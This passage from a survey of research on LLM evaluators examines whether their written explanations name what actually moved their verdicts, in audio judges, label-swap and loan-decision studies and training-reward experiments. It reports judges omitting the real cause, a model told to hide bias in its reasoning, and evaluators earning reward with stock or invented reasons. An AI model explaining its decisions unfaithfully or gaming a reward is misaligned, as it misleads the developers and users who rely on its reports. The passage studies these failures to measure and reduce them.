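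Having a correct answer to compare with therefore probably helps, though neither study ran the same evaluator with and without one. It doesn't guarantee a correct explanation, since Prometheus had a reference answer and still wrote that Suresh was facing west. Other models' arguments can even make an evaluator less likely to check for itself. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss did its own verification when only one participant had argued a case. When it had opening statements from both a proposer and a critic, it often repeated their claims as if it had checked them, even when its verdict was right. Judges from the Qwen3.5 family, however, worked through the problem themselves in nearly every right verdict.

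Newer models also differ in how often they report errors. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared their reviews of research papers. Depending on the version, 33% to 62% of the reviews by Gemini 4 models mentioned a mathematical or technical error. For GPT models the share was between 8% and 29%, and no review by Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8 mentioned one. These rates don't show whether the Gemini models are finding real errors that the others miss or reporting errors that don't exist. Having the models review papers with planted errors could settle this.

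An evaluator may also avoid an error without mentioning it. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) had eight models act as court judges and planted an error in the lawyers' material, with the correct record available. The error got into 2.9% of 3,832 rulings, but the models named and corrected it in only 9%. They may sometimes have recalled the real case instead of checking the record. When the prompt stated a duty to correct errors, the correction rate rose to 25%. For Claude Opus 5 it rose from 53% to 84%, while two other models did not improve.

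## Whether the explanation names what moved the verdict

Rationale consistency measures whether an evaluator lists the faults that experts found. An evaluator could list all of them and still reach its verdict because of something else, such as the length of the output or a label next to it.

### Agreement, truth and cause

An explanation agrees with its verdict if its reasons would support that verdict. It is accurate if the output has the faults or merits the explanation mentions. It names the cause if the verdict would have been different without the feature it mentions.

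In the founding-date example, where length drove the score, the explanation is true and agrees with the score but doesn't name its cause. The wrong year is a real error that would justify a low score for factual accuracy, but the evaluator took the points off for length.

A reader can check agreement and truth by reading, but finding the cause takes an experiment.

### Changing one feature at a time

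A researcher makes two versions of each input that differ in a single feature, runs the evaluator on both and counts how many verdicts change. If any do, the researcher checks how often the explanations mention that feature.

Evaluators sometimes change their verdict when they get the same input twice, so the count needs a correction for chance. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, use

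E = CR − RR,

where CR is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the judge gets an identical prompt again, and RR is the share that stay the same after the change. If a judge repeats 96% of its verdicts but keeps only 85% after a change of tone, the tone accounts for 11 points.

If the feature changed 15% of the verdicts, a faithful evaluator could reasonably leave it out of the other 85% of explanations. The rate of mentions should therefore be compared with 15%, not 100%.

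The test can miss a cause when another cause is enough to produce the same score. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) describes this problem for tests that insert one word at a time. Suppose the wrong year and the length were each enough for a score of 2. Correcting only the year or only halving the summary would leave the score at 2, so the test would wrongly rule out both causes.

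Sometimes a researcher can move a suspected cue instead of removing it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) does this with judges that must find the faulty step in a record. It leaves the error in place, moves the cue to another step and checks whether the judge's answer moves with it. This distinguishes a cue that the judge uses from one that merely tends to occur near the error.

### Six judges of speech

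The most detailed test of this kind is on judges that listen to recordings. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) audited six judges: four models fine-tuned to rate speech, plus Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Five of them compare pairs of clips and explain their choices, while one of the fine-tuned models returns only a score.

The judges received each pair in both orders. A win for the altered clip counted as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Fifteen listeners also chose the better clip in a small sample of 60 pairs, making 449 judgments in total.

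| Comparison | Judges' mean preference (range) | Listeners' mean preference | Mentions in explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 dB louder vs original | 0.578 (0.541–0.616) | 0.612 | Loudness words 0%; amplitude, dB or level 0.94% (UniSRM only) |
| Richer vs concise wording | 0.707 (0.570–0.846) | 0.547 | Length words 0–3% (three judges) |
| Sad vs neutral | 0.403 (0.328–0.555) | 0.217 | Emotion rarely named |
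| Happy vs neutral | 0.531 (0.470–0.598) | 0.407 | Emotion rarely named |

For the loudness test, Huo and colleagues took 80 synthetic utterances and changed only the volume. An increase of 6 dB roughly doubles the amplitude. All five judges and the listeners preferred the louder clip. The researchers still call this a shortcut, arguing that turning up the volume doesn't improve the speech. Volume was the only difference between the clips, so only volume can explain a consistent preference.

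In the 6 dB test, UniSRM, one of the specialised judges, preferred the louder clip at a rate of 0.575. The rate over both orders would be 0.5 if volume had no effect, so volume changed at least 7.5% of its verdicts. None of its explanations used words like "loud" or "volume", and only 0.94% mentioned amplitude, dB or level, but all of them used general terms such as prosody, naturalness or quality. The 0.94% would match 6 explanations out of 640, the total number of comparisons at the four volume levels tested, so the word counts may cover all four levels. UniSRM's average shift over those levels is only about 3 points, so the gap between cause and explanation may be smaller than the 6 dB result suggests.

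UniSRM's explanations most clearly omitted the cause of its verdicts in a side test on silence. When the researchers added a second of silence to both ends of a clip, UniSRM's preference for that clip fell to 0.069. The silence therefore changed at least 43% of its verdicts, but only 1.25% of its explanations mentioned padding or silence at the start or end. The other judges had no clear preference about silence.

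The researchers tested richness with 149 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, such as "Perth is used for other settlements worldwide" and a wordier original. Duration alone doesn't explain the judges' preference for the richer clip. They tended to reject the concise clip when it was lengthened with silence (0.41) or played twice (0.46), and they still preferred the richer clip to a padded one of equal length (0.70). Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro to ignore length lowered its preference only from 0.701 to 0.695.

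This is weaker evidence against the explanations than the silence test, because the two clips contain different speech. If the fuller sentence sounded better, "more natural" would accurately explain the choice. The listeners split almost evenly, which suggests it didn't sound better, but they heard only 18 of these pairs.

The emotion test used recordings of ten people reading the same 20 sentences in neutral, happy, sad and angry voices. Listeners disliked the sad clips even more than the judges did. They also tended to prefer neutral clips to happy ones, while the judges slightly preferred the happy ones.

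Repetition is a partial exception to the pattern of omission. When the concise clip played twice, Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned the repetition in 5.7% of its explanations, UniSRM in 10.5%, SpeechJudge-GRM in 21.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 27.9%. UniSRM rejected the repeated clip 80.6% of the time when it mentioned the repetition and 45.1% when it didn't, so its mentions are somewhat related to its verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro's low rate is at most a minor fault, because repetition hardly affected its choices.

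### What counting words can miss

Huo and colleagues searched the explanations for lists of words, which can miss a cue that a judge describes in other words. For example, SpeechJudge-GRM gave a neutral clip 9 out of 10 and a sad one 2, describing the sad clip as flat, slow, robotic and full of unnatural pauses. The explanation never names the emotion, but it probably does name what lowered the score, because the sadness was heard as flatness and slowness. Its main weakness is that it treats sadness as a defect of the voice.

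A single explanation that uses a broad term such as "prosody" can reasonably be defended, since the term can refer to several properties of speech and may also cover the cue. But UniSRM used such terms in all the explanations checked for loudness and for silence. These explanations are generic by the substitution test, because a reader couldn't tell from them which feature had mattered.

The audit doesn't show that the explanations are false, or that the judges' internal computations lack the cue that the explanations omit. It also has no human baseline for the explanations, because the listeners only chose a clip or declared a tie. People who prefer a slightly louder recording might not mention the volume either.

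### Labels that text judges leave out

The test is easier to run on text evaluators, because a researcher can add a label without changing the answers. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. After each pair they added invented statements, for example that one answer dated from 2025 and the other from 1950.

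GPT-4o chose the first factual answer 72% of the time when that answer was labelled 2025 and 42% when it was labelled 1950. It also favoured answers attributed to an expert over those attributed to an unknown source. None of the explanations from either judge mentioned a label, and they cited qualities such as clarity and completeness instead.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by some of the same researchers, covers six judges and adds labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The results below are for two of the labels on stories. The shift is the change, in percentage points, in how often a judge chose the first story when the labels were swapped.

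| Judge | Year: shift | Year: mentioned | Education: shift | Education: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

Swapping the years changed Claude 3 Haiku's choice in at least 71 of 100 pairs, and no explanation mentioned a year. The figure is a minimum because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

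On factual questions, Gemma mentioned the year in 46% of its explanations and Qwen in 57%, while their verdicts shifted by 37 and 32 points respectively. That is enough mentions to cover every changed verdict, but the study doesn't report whether they appeared in the explanations of those verdicts. Preferring a recent answer can be sensible when the question is factual. If a judge does so and mentions the year, its explanation is faithful whether or not the preference is wise.

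Explanations can also mention a cue that made little or no difference to the verdict. On factual questions, Gemma mentioned the author's ethnicity in 25% of explanations and Qwen in 46%, but Gemma's choices shifted by 0 points and Qwen's by 3. A developer who read only the explanations would look for racial bias where the test found almost none and would miss the much larger effect of the year on the other judges.

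Tapwal and colleagues gave five small open models two paraphrases of the same summary, falsely labelling one as written by an LLM and the other as written by an older program. Even when the labels left the verdict unchanged, the wording of the explanation changed. In Mistral 7B, about 43% of the explanations in these cases leaned towards the favoured label, compared with 10% or less in three of the other models. The measure is rough because it only compares the explanation's wording with a description of each label.

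They treat insensitivity to such labels as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation. A judge that ignores labels could still give an inaccurate account of how length affected its verdict. Faithfulness alone doesn't require this insensitivity, since a biased judge's explanation can include the bias.

### Looking only where the decision changed

Counting mentions across all explanations mixes cases where the label mattered with cases where it didn't. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, count mentions only where changing a feature flipped the decision. They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, and used another model to judge whether the reasoning cited the changed feature, going by meaning. That model agreed with human judgments on 84 of 100 samples. Most of its errors were finding a mention where people found none,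 which would make omissions look rarer than they are.

In one comparison, pairs of loan applications differed only in a sentence about religion. Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one published pair, it rejected one version, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, saying that creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Each explanation fits its decision and cites a real figure, but that figure can't explain why the decisions differed, because it was the same in both versions.

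The reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. That is low, but some of the flips were probably due to chance, because the model answered each version only once. If, hypothetically, 10% of decisions flipped and the net effect was 3.7 points, religion might account for only 37% of the flips, and the 12.4% should be compared with that figure rather than 100%.

The researchers also tested the method by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour certain applicants, and either to hide this in its reasoning or to state it. The method caught 85% of the hidden biases and flagged none of the stated ones. Models also differ in what they disclose without such instructions. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1.

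### Newer judges

Most of the judges in the label studies date from 2024 and 2025, and some of their biases have since faded. Lukassen and colleagues found that swapping the order of two answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts beyond chance for five LLM judges from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 for two judges from 2024. An emotional tone or an invented citation still affected the newer judges about as much as the older ones. All the judges wrote a short explanation before the verdict, but the study analysed only the verdicts. Searching these explanations for mentions of the tone or the citation would show whether current models name these cues. Counting mentions wouldn't be enough to tell whether an explanation gives the real reason for a verdict, because an emotional rewrite can also make an answer less clear, and the lack of clarity might be the real reason.

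*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) provides some evidence about explanations from newer models. Its judges checked whether answers cited an internet standard that a newer one had replaced. The judges saw the title, date and abstract of both standards. In one condition they also saw a line from an incomplete record, which wrongly listed the old standard as in force.

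| Judge | Outdated citations caught without the record | Caught with the record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

For most of the missed citations, the judges returned no finding, so there was no explanation that could mention the record. This was partly because the reply format had no code for a conflict between the record and the documents. When the researchers added one, Gemini 3.1 Pro used it for 14 of the 24 citations, but the other judges rarely or never did. Trusting an official record is more defensible than trusting a label that says 1950, but a user who believes the judge compared the documents should know that the approval was based on the record.

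A model's hidden reasoning may include a cause that its visible explanation omits. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that reasoning models acknowledged hints more often in their thinking than in the answers they showed users. A developer with access to that thinking should therefore read it too.

### Who needs to know the cause

An explanation can help a reader even if it doesn't identify what caused the verdict. To help someone check or improve an output, it only has to be specific and correct. The note about 1987 is both, even when length decided the score.

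A developer debugging the evaluator also needs to know what caused the verdict. If the explanation cites a date error but the summary's length lowered the score, the developer may work on how the evaluator checks dates while long summaries keep getting low scores. People who want a different verdict next time need to know the cause too. A loan applicant who reads that their debt ratio was too high may work on lowering it when another sentence in the application decided the case.

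An explanation that leaves out the cause of a verdict might still help a developer predict what the model will do. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, found that models' explanations helped users predict the models' outputs on altered inputs for news summaries, but left much more room for improvement for medical suggestions. The models were explaining text they had written, not verdicts on other text.

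A developer can also treat the explanation as a hypothesis and test it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that investigates odd model behaviour by editing the prompt and running the model again. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function's results in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the names had caused most of the errors. An investigation with 5 to 15 edits costs about $1 to $2. Training models on these investigations to explain their own behaviour gave mixed results, so a developer who needs the cause still has to run the edits.

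## Why evaluators write generic explanations, and what changes it

An evaluator that calls a summary "coherent, with minor inaccuracies" may have missed a specific error, such as a wrong year. Or it may have noticed the error and still written a generic explanation, because its training data were full of them, because its training never rewarded better ones, or because developers tune chat assistants to write inoffensive prose. More than one of these can be true of the same evaluator. The evidence is strongest for the training reward, because researchers have changed it and counted the kinds of reasons evaluators then gave.

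### When the evaluator can't find the error

A model asked to explain its evaluation has to write something, even if it can't solve the problem itself. In that case it has no particular error to report, but it can still write sentences that would be true of most outputs. A reference answer should help, because the model then only has to compare the output with that answer.

Kim and colleagues tested the value of reference answers by retraining the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of Prometheus, leaving out one component of the training each time. They measured how closely its scores correlated with GPT-4's.

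| Training set-up | Feedback Bench, familiar rubrics | Feedback Bench, new rubrics | Vicuna Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| Without the rubric | 0.837 | 0.745 | 0.355 |
| Without written feedback | 0.668 | 0.673 | 0.413 |
| Without the reference answer | 0.642 | 0.626 | 0.349 |

Removing the reference answer lowered the correlations between scores the most on all three sets, but Kim and colleagues didn't compare the feedback that the retrained models wrote. A model without a reference answer might score less accurately and still write feedback that is just as specific, but more often wrong.

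Part of the drop may also be specific to Feedback Bench. GPT-4 wrote those outputs to fit a given score, such as a 2, with the reference answer in its prompt, so the reference carries information about how GPT-4 wrote them. On Vicuna Bench, where the outputs came from other models, the drop was about half as large, and leaving out the rubric caused nearly as large a drop as leaving out the reference.

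Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, had six current models review short Python and Java programs, some correct and some with a planted bug. When the prompt asked for a verdict, an explanation and a fix, the models accepted only 0.8% of the buggy programs. Other models then checked the explanations for the correct rejections and found that 99.5% identified the planted bug. These checkers had first sorted 120 control explanations without a mistake, including 30 that attributed the bug to an unchanged line of the same program.

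So models that can find a fault usually name it, at least in a short program where the prompt also requires a repair. This result and the lower pass rates on difficult pairs in the planted-error study both fit the idea that evaluators write vague explanations because they haven't found the fault. But Farrag's study doesn't test that idea, because it didn't make the fault harder to find while keeping everything else the same. An easy way to test it properly would be to give one evaluator the same faulty outputs with and without a reference answer, and count how many explanations name the error in each case.

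### Rubric words in prompts and training data

An evaluator has the rubric's wording available whenever it grades. In the essay rubric printed in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026), a 2 for the use of evidence means "Insufficient or weakly connected evidence". An evaluator that has chosen a 2 can repeat that phrase, and its explanation will match the score.

Kim and colleagues tried to prevent this by instructing GPT-4 not to copy and paste the rubric into the training feedback, and to keep the rubric's keywords out of the outputs it was grading. They didn't train a second Prometheus on feedback written without these instructions, so their effect is unknown.

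The closest thing to an experiment on generic reasons as training data comes from Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*. The models in it were learning to answer questions, not to judge answers. Each training example had a prompt x, a preferred answer, a rejected answer and a reason r, written by a language model, for the preference. The usual training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Just and colleagues added a second term, which also trains the model to produce the reason:

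loss = −[log σ(βΔ) + γ · log π(r | x, preference)],

averaged over the examples. Here Δ is the amount by which training has favoured the preferred answer over the rejected one, σ squeezes that into a probability, π is the model, and β and γ are weights.

Just and colleagues compared detailed reasons, which pointed to particular parts of the prompt and answers, with general ones. The model trained on general reasons needed fewer examples to reach a high win rate against the model before this training, as judged by GPT-4o. They suggest that general reasons repeat the same qualities from one example to the next, such as clarity, conciseness and directness, so a model learns them quickly. If the same is true of evaluators, one trained on a mixture of reasons would learn the general ones first. This is a conjecture, because the study tested a different task.

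Other results from the same study support this. When Just and colleagues shuffled the detailed reasons so that each described the wrong pair, the resulting model won less than 1% of comparisons with a model trained on the originals, so the detailed reasons must have contained much that was true only of their own examples. Shuffling should do much less damage to general reasons, but the study shuffled only the detailed ones. It did reverse the meaning of the general reasons, and the model trained on those lost 87% of comparisons and won 10%. Models also adopt the qualities that the reasons praise. On one of the two datasets, training with reasons produced answers that were on average less than a fifth as long as those from ordinary DPO, and Just and colleagues connect shorter answers with reasons that mention conciseness.

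A common way to stop evaluators from repeating the rubric's wording is to make them quote the text they are criticizing. In the basketball reports, explanations with a correct error span were rarely vague, though nobody ran the same evaluator with and without the quotation requirement. A program can check that a quotation occurs in the output, which rules out invented quotations but not irrelevant ones. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* goes further and converts the rubric into a checklist before grading starts. Each item specifies a type of evidence and a rule for using it, and the checklist stays fixed while the evaluator grades all the essays. For images, *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) compares boxes drawn around the faulty region with written explanations as a training signal.

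The layout of the reply may matter as much as its vocabulary. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) attributes made-up rationales to formats that ask for the score first, and it isolates the effect of order by keeping the rubric's wording the same. Tapwal and colleagues propose a protocol, Proof-Before-Preference, to counter explanations that follow irrelevant labels.

### Training that rewards only the verdict

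Many evaluators learn by reinforcement learning on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. The evaluator writes its reasons and its choice, and the reward is 1 if the choice matches the human one and 0 if it doesn't. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, explain why this is a poor way to train the reasons. In mathematics, a model rarely reaches the right answer by faulty steps, because there are so many wrong answers. But a random choice between two responses is right half the time, so an evaluator can give faulty reasons and still earn the reward.

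A comparison of models' critiques with those of human annotators showed that the models often made the correct choice but gave a flawed critique. The rate was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter evaluator. This mismatch was very rare on maths problems. In one example, two responses explain the causes of the French Revolution. The evaluator says both are factually correct and prefers the first for its structure and comprehensive approach. The human annotator preferred the first because the second contained historical errors.

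The training method explains how such reasons could spread. The evaluator writes several judgments of the same pair, and each one gets an advantage,

A = (R − average R) / (standard deviation of R),

where R is its reward. Training makes every token in a judgment more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. Suppose, as an invented example, that two of four judgments choose correctly, one for a reason that experts also gave and the other because "Response A is more detailed". The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so both correct judgments get an advantage of +1. Training reinforces the stock sentence exactly as much as the real reason.

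Wang and colleagues, the Qwen team that devised rationale consistency, tested whether this happens in practice. They trained two Qwen3 models on HelpSteer3 twice, with the same procedure each time and only the reward different. One reward was the verdict alone. The other multiplied it by a score for the reasons:

R = R_rationale × R_outcome.

R_outcome is 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one. R_rationale is the average precision of the evaluator's list of reasons, which depends on how many of the experts' points it matches and how near the top the matches are:

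R_rationale = Σ P(k) · m(k) / |H|.

Here m(k) is 1 if the k-th reason matches an expert point and 0 otherwise, P(k) is the share of the first k reasons that match, and |H| is the number of expert points. If there are four expert points and the evaluator's first and third reasons match, the score is (1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. If the second and third match instead, the score falls to (1/2 + 2/3)/4 = 0.29.

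Under this reward, a right choice with only stock reasons gets a reward of zero. In the invented example, if the good judgment scores 0.5 for its reasons, the four rewards are 0.5, 0, 0 and 0. The good judgment's advantage is now +1.7, while the judgment with the stock sentence gets −0.6, the same as the two wrong choices.

Before training, rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 pairs was 0.251. It fell to 0.211 with the verdict-only reward and rose to 0.372 with the combined one. That rise should be discounted somewhat, because the combined reward trains the model on nearly the same quantity that the test measures, with data from the same source. The creative-writing pairs are a fairer test because they had different annotators. On those pairs, consistency started at 0.239, fell to 0.168 with the verdict-only reward and reached 0.253 with the combined one. A gain of 0.014 on 207 pairs could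 easily be chance, so the combined reward's main benefit on unfamiliar material was to prevent the decline.

With the verdict-only reward, the evaluator also cited evidence less often and made more statements such as "the code has a logical error" or "Response B is more detailed". The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%, and reasons that nobody could verify or refute also became more common. With the combined reward, one-sided praise fell to 0.05% of reasons, and 98.7% of reasons cited evidence. One-sided praise isn't always generic, since it may mention a particular merit, and the labels came from another model, DeepSeek-R1. Even so, this is the clearest evidence that a training reward can produce generic explanations. Both versions earned almost the same reward for their verdicts during training, so a developer who tracked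 only that reward would have missed the difference in their explanations.

Rewarding the reasons also made the verdicts more accurate on two sets of difficult comparisons. RM-Bench tests whether an evaluator notices subtle differences and resists the influence of style, and JudgeBench tests knowledge and reasoning.

| Evaluator and reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, verdict only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
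| Qwen3-14B, verdict and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, verdict only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, verdict and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

The most striking gain, from 76.2% to 95.2% for the larger model on JudgeBench's code questions, is less certain. The percentages are consistent with a set of only 42 pairs, which would make the gain a difference of eight pairs.

The Qwen team then used the larger evaluators to train another model, which they tested on a set of user requests called Arena Hard v2. On creative writing, the model scored 69.1% when its evaluator had learned from reasons and 62.0% when it hadn't. On hard prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The team suggests that creative requests often contain constraints, such as a word limit, and that an evaluator trained only on verdicts is easier to fool about whether a response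 meets them.

Rewarding only the reasons failed. Since nothing then depended on the verdict, the evaluator started to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

All this depends on experts' written reasons for preferring one response, which most datasets don't include. Wang, Wang and colleagues asked whether a model could check the critiques without those comments. On 49 hand-labelled examples, GPT-5 mini judged critiques correctly 49% of the time without the human critique, but 86% of the time when it measured how well they matched the core of that critique. They therefore trained another model to predict this match on data that has only verdicts. *EnGRICH* (2026) has a similar aim but turns the human critiques into reusable criteria, which it applies to such data.

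### Rewarding explanations that predict a rating

Ghari and colleagues need no written reasons from people. In their framework, Exp-Eval, the small model that writes the explanations first learns to imitate a large one, GPT-OSS-120B. Reinforcement learning then rewards this explainer with

R(e) = log π(r | x, y, e),

which is the logarithm of the probability that the second small model, the rating module, gives to the real human rating r after reading the input x, the output y and the explanation e. An explanation earns more if it makes that rating easier to predict.

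This second stage of training raised the rank correlation between the model's ratings and human ratings from 0.464 to 0.480 for summaries, from 0.665 to 0.709 for the safety of an AI assistant and from 0.251 to 0.346 for book recommendations. Before the second stage, it wasn't clear that writing explanations helped, because a model that rated without them did better on safety (0.672) and books (0.286).

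An explanation can earn this reward without telling a person anything. Suppose people gave the summary with the wrong founding year a 2. In this invented case, the rating module assigns a 2 a probability of 0.6 when given "minor inaccuracies" and 0.5 when told that 1987 should be 1978. The rewards are −0.51 and −0.69, so training favours the generic phrase. A false complaint would earn just as much if it tended to appear alongside low ratings.

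The format makes this easier, because each criterion's assessment ends with a score from 0 to 1, and the explainer can help the rating module by improving those scores without changing the text. Ghari and colleagues also retrain the rating module on the explainer's own text, so the two could settle on phrases that are more useful to the rating module than to a reader. There is no evidence that this happened, but there is also little sign that the text became more informative. The second stage hardly changed the acceptance rates for usefulness, even for books, where the correlation improved most. Ghari and colleagues acknowledge that no people checked the decisions to accept or reject.

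### The manner of a general assistant

Kim and colleagues suspect that Prometheus is critical because it was trained only to evaluate. If so, GPT-4 may be neutral because it was trained as a general assistant. Companies also tune assistants to be agreeable, which could explain the indiscriminate praise in LLM reviews.

This is still a conjecture. Testing it would require two versions of one model, one with assistant tuning and one without, to explain the same verdicts. Kim and colleagues came close when they trained Prometheus from plain Llama 2 instead of the chat version. Its scores correlated slightly less well with GPT-4's on all three sets, so chat tuning hadn't harmed the scoring. They didn't compare the feedback, however. GPT-5 is evidence against a strong version of the claim, because it is a general assistant and probably used less stock criticism per word than human reviewers did.

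Mun, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *GOODPOINT*, tried to train a model to give less generic feedback. They collected reviews of about 19,000 papers submitted to ICLR, with the authors' replies. A comment counted as successful if the authors agreed with it and promised to revise the paper or address the comment in future work. They first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate successful comments, then used DPO to make it prefer better comments to worse ones. Some of the worse comments were ones that authors had rejected, and others were good comments that GPT-5 mini had made worse in one of five ways, such as by removing every detail specific to the paper.

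Specificity rose by 0.75 on a five-point scale, but an LLM judge gave those scores, based on how closely the comments were tied to the paper. In a smaller test, 13 researchers rated comments on their own manuscripts, and their average specificity rating rose by 0.61, from 2.89 for the untrained model to 3.50 for the trained one. One researcher complained that the untrained model's feedback was too vague to judge whether it was valid.

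The training changed several things at once, so we can't tell from it why the original feedback was generic. The examples with the details removed may not have contributed much, because the model that checked the spoiled comments recognized missing details only 62.5% of the time, compared with at least 94% for the other four kinds of damage. Mun and colleagues also used blunt, dismissive rewrites as examples of what to avoid. The trained model became more specific even as it was pushed towards a supportive tone, which suggests that politeness isn't the obstacle to specific feedback.

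Gemini 3 Flash, a general assistant with no such training, did better than either model, with a specificity rating of 4.42. The evaluator's ability to find something specific to say seems to matter more here than an assistant's manner.

### The price of asking for detail

An evaluator that must name a fault may invent one or exaggerate a trivial one. Some annotators already found Prometheus too critical, and Farrag notes that longer critiques of code can invent more bugs. In code review, researchers can measure this harm by running tests to check whether a rejected program was wrong.

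*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that asking models to justify their verdict and propose a fix raised the share of correct programs they rejected by 3.8 to 52 percentage points. Farrag repeated the study with newer models and checked the labels. Some of the benchmark's test code had never run its checks, and 79 programs that had passed a first audit of the labels turned out to contain defects. Some of the apparently invented faults were therefore real. With the corrected labels, the models rejected 3.7% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 5.9% when also asked for an explanation and a fix.

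The extra false rejections may be worth accepting if bugs are common. Farrag estimates that if 10 of 100 programs have bugs, the fuller review adds about two false rejections and supplies about nine fixes that pass the tests. At the same rates, if only 1 program in 100 had a bug, the developer would still get about two extra false rejections but only one fix.

A proposed fix also gives the developer something to run. The original study's filter runs the program and the fix, and overturns a rejection that the results don't support. In Farrag's replication, the filter reversed 62 of 195 false rejections when it could use the benchmark's hidden tests. A criticism of an essay can't be run, so the usual substitute is a second model that checks the first. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) uses one for mathematical proofs, because a verifier rewarded only for its scores could earn the full reward while inventing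 faults. The second model checks whether each fault exists and whether the faults justify the score, and its judgment becomes part of the verifier's reward. *CAPE* (2025) reports that a check of this kind reduced the rate of invented issues from 19% to 4%. It would also be useful to know how many real issues the check threw out.

The experiments on rewarding reasons measured this drawback less well. The Qwen team counted seven kinds of flaw in its evaluators' reasons, but false statements about the responses weren't among them. Average precision doesn't discourage such statements much either. An unmatched reason lowers the score only if a matched one comes after it, so an evaluator can add any number of doubtful complaints to the end of its list without penalty. Wang, Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving nitpicks out of the comparison and using a measure that falls when the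 evaluator adds points that people didn't make. They had found that a reward for coverage alone encouraged gaming. Exp-Eval's criteria for a useful explanation don't include whether it is true.

In a small test by Mun and colleagues, researchers judged 58.1% of the trained model's comments valid, compared with 41.5% for the untrained model and 72.3% for Gemini 3 Flash. With just over 60 comments from each model, the improvement from training falls just short of statistical significance, but it gives no sign that the extra detail was invented. All three models were more likely than human reviewers to raise points that the paper already dealt with. The trained model also wrote about 6 comments per paper instead of 21, so its list needed less padding with weak ones.

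## Whether explanations help people and models do better

An evaluator can name a real error and still be no help, because the reader had already found the error or would have accepted the verdict anyway. Let A(v) be how well someone does a task with the verdict alone, and A(v, e) how well they do it with the verdict and the explanation. The usefulness of the explanation is

U = A(v, e) − A(v).

For a rater who must accept or reject a yes-or-no verdict, A can be the rater's accuracy. Let a be the share of the evaluator's verdicts that are right, r the share of right verdicts the rater accepts and w the share of wrong verdicts the rater accepts. The rater is correct after accepting a right verdict or rejecting a wrong one, so

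A = a·r + (1 − a)·(1 − w).

In an invented example, explanations raise acceptance of right verdicts from 85% to 95% and acceptance of wrong ones from 40% to 60%.

| Evaluator's accuracy | Rater's accuracy, verdict alone | Rater's accuracy, with explanation | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 84% | +4 points |
| 60% | 75% | 73% | −2 points |

The explanations raise acceptance of wrong verdicts by twice as many points as acceptance of right ones, so they help only if the evaluator is right more than two thirds of the time. Even with the better evaluator, the rater becomes worse at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, as the gap between the two acceptance rates shrinks from 45 points to 35. The gain comes from the rater trusting the evaluator more when it is usually right. A note stating the evaluator's accuracy might have had the same effect.

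Researchers call it over-reliance when help leads people to accept wrong verdicts they would otherwise have rejected. A single accuracy figure can hide it, so good experiments separate the results for right and wrong verdicts.

### Checking facts with an evaluator's help

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind came close to the comparison in the formula. They had an AI rater check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The rater searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The final verdict was the majority of up to 50 runs, and the share of runs that agreed served as the AI's confidence. The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for crowd workers without help.

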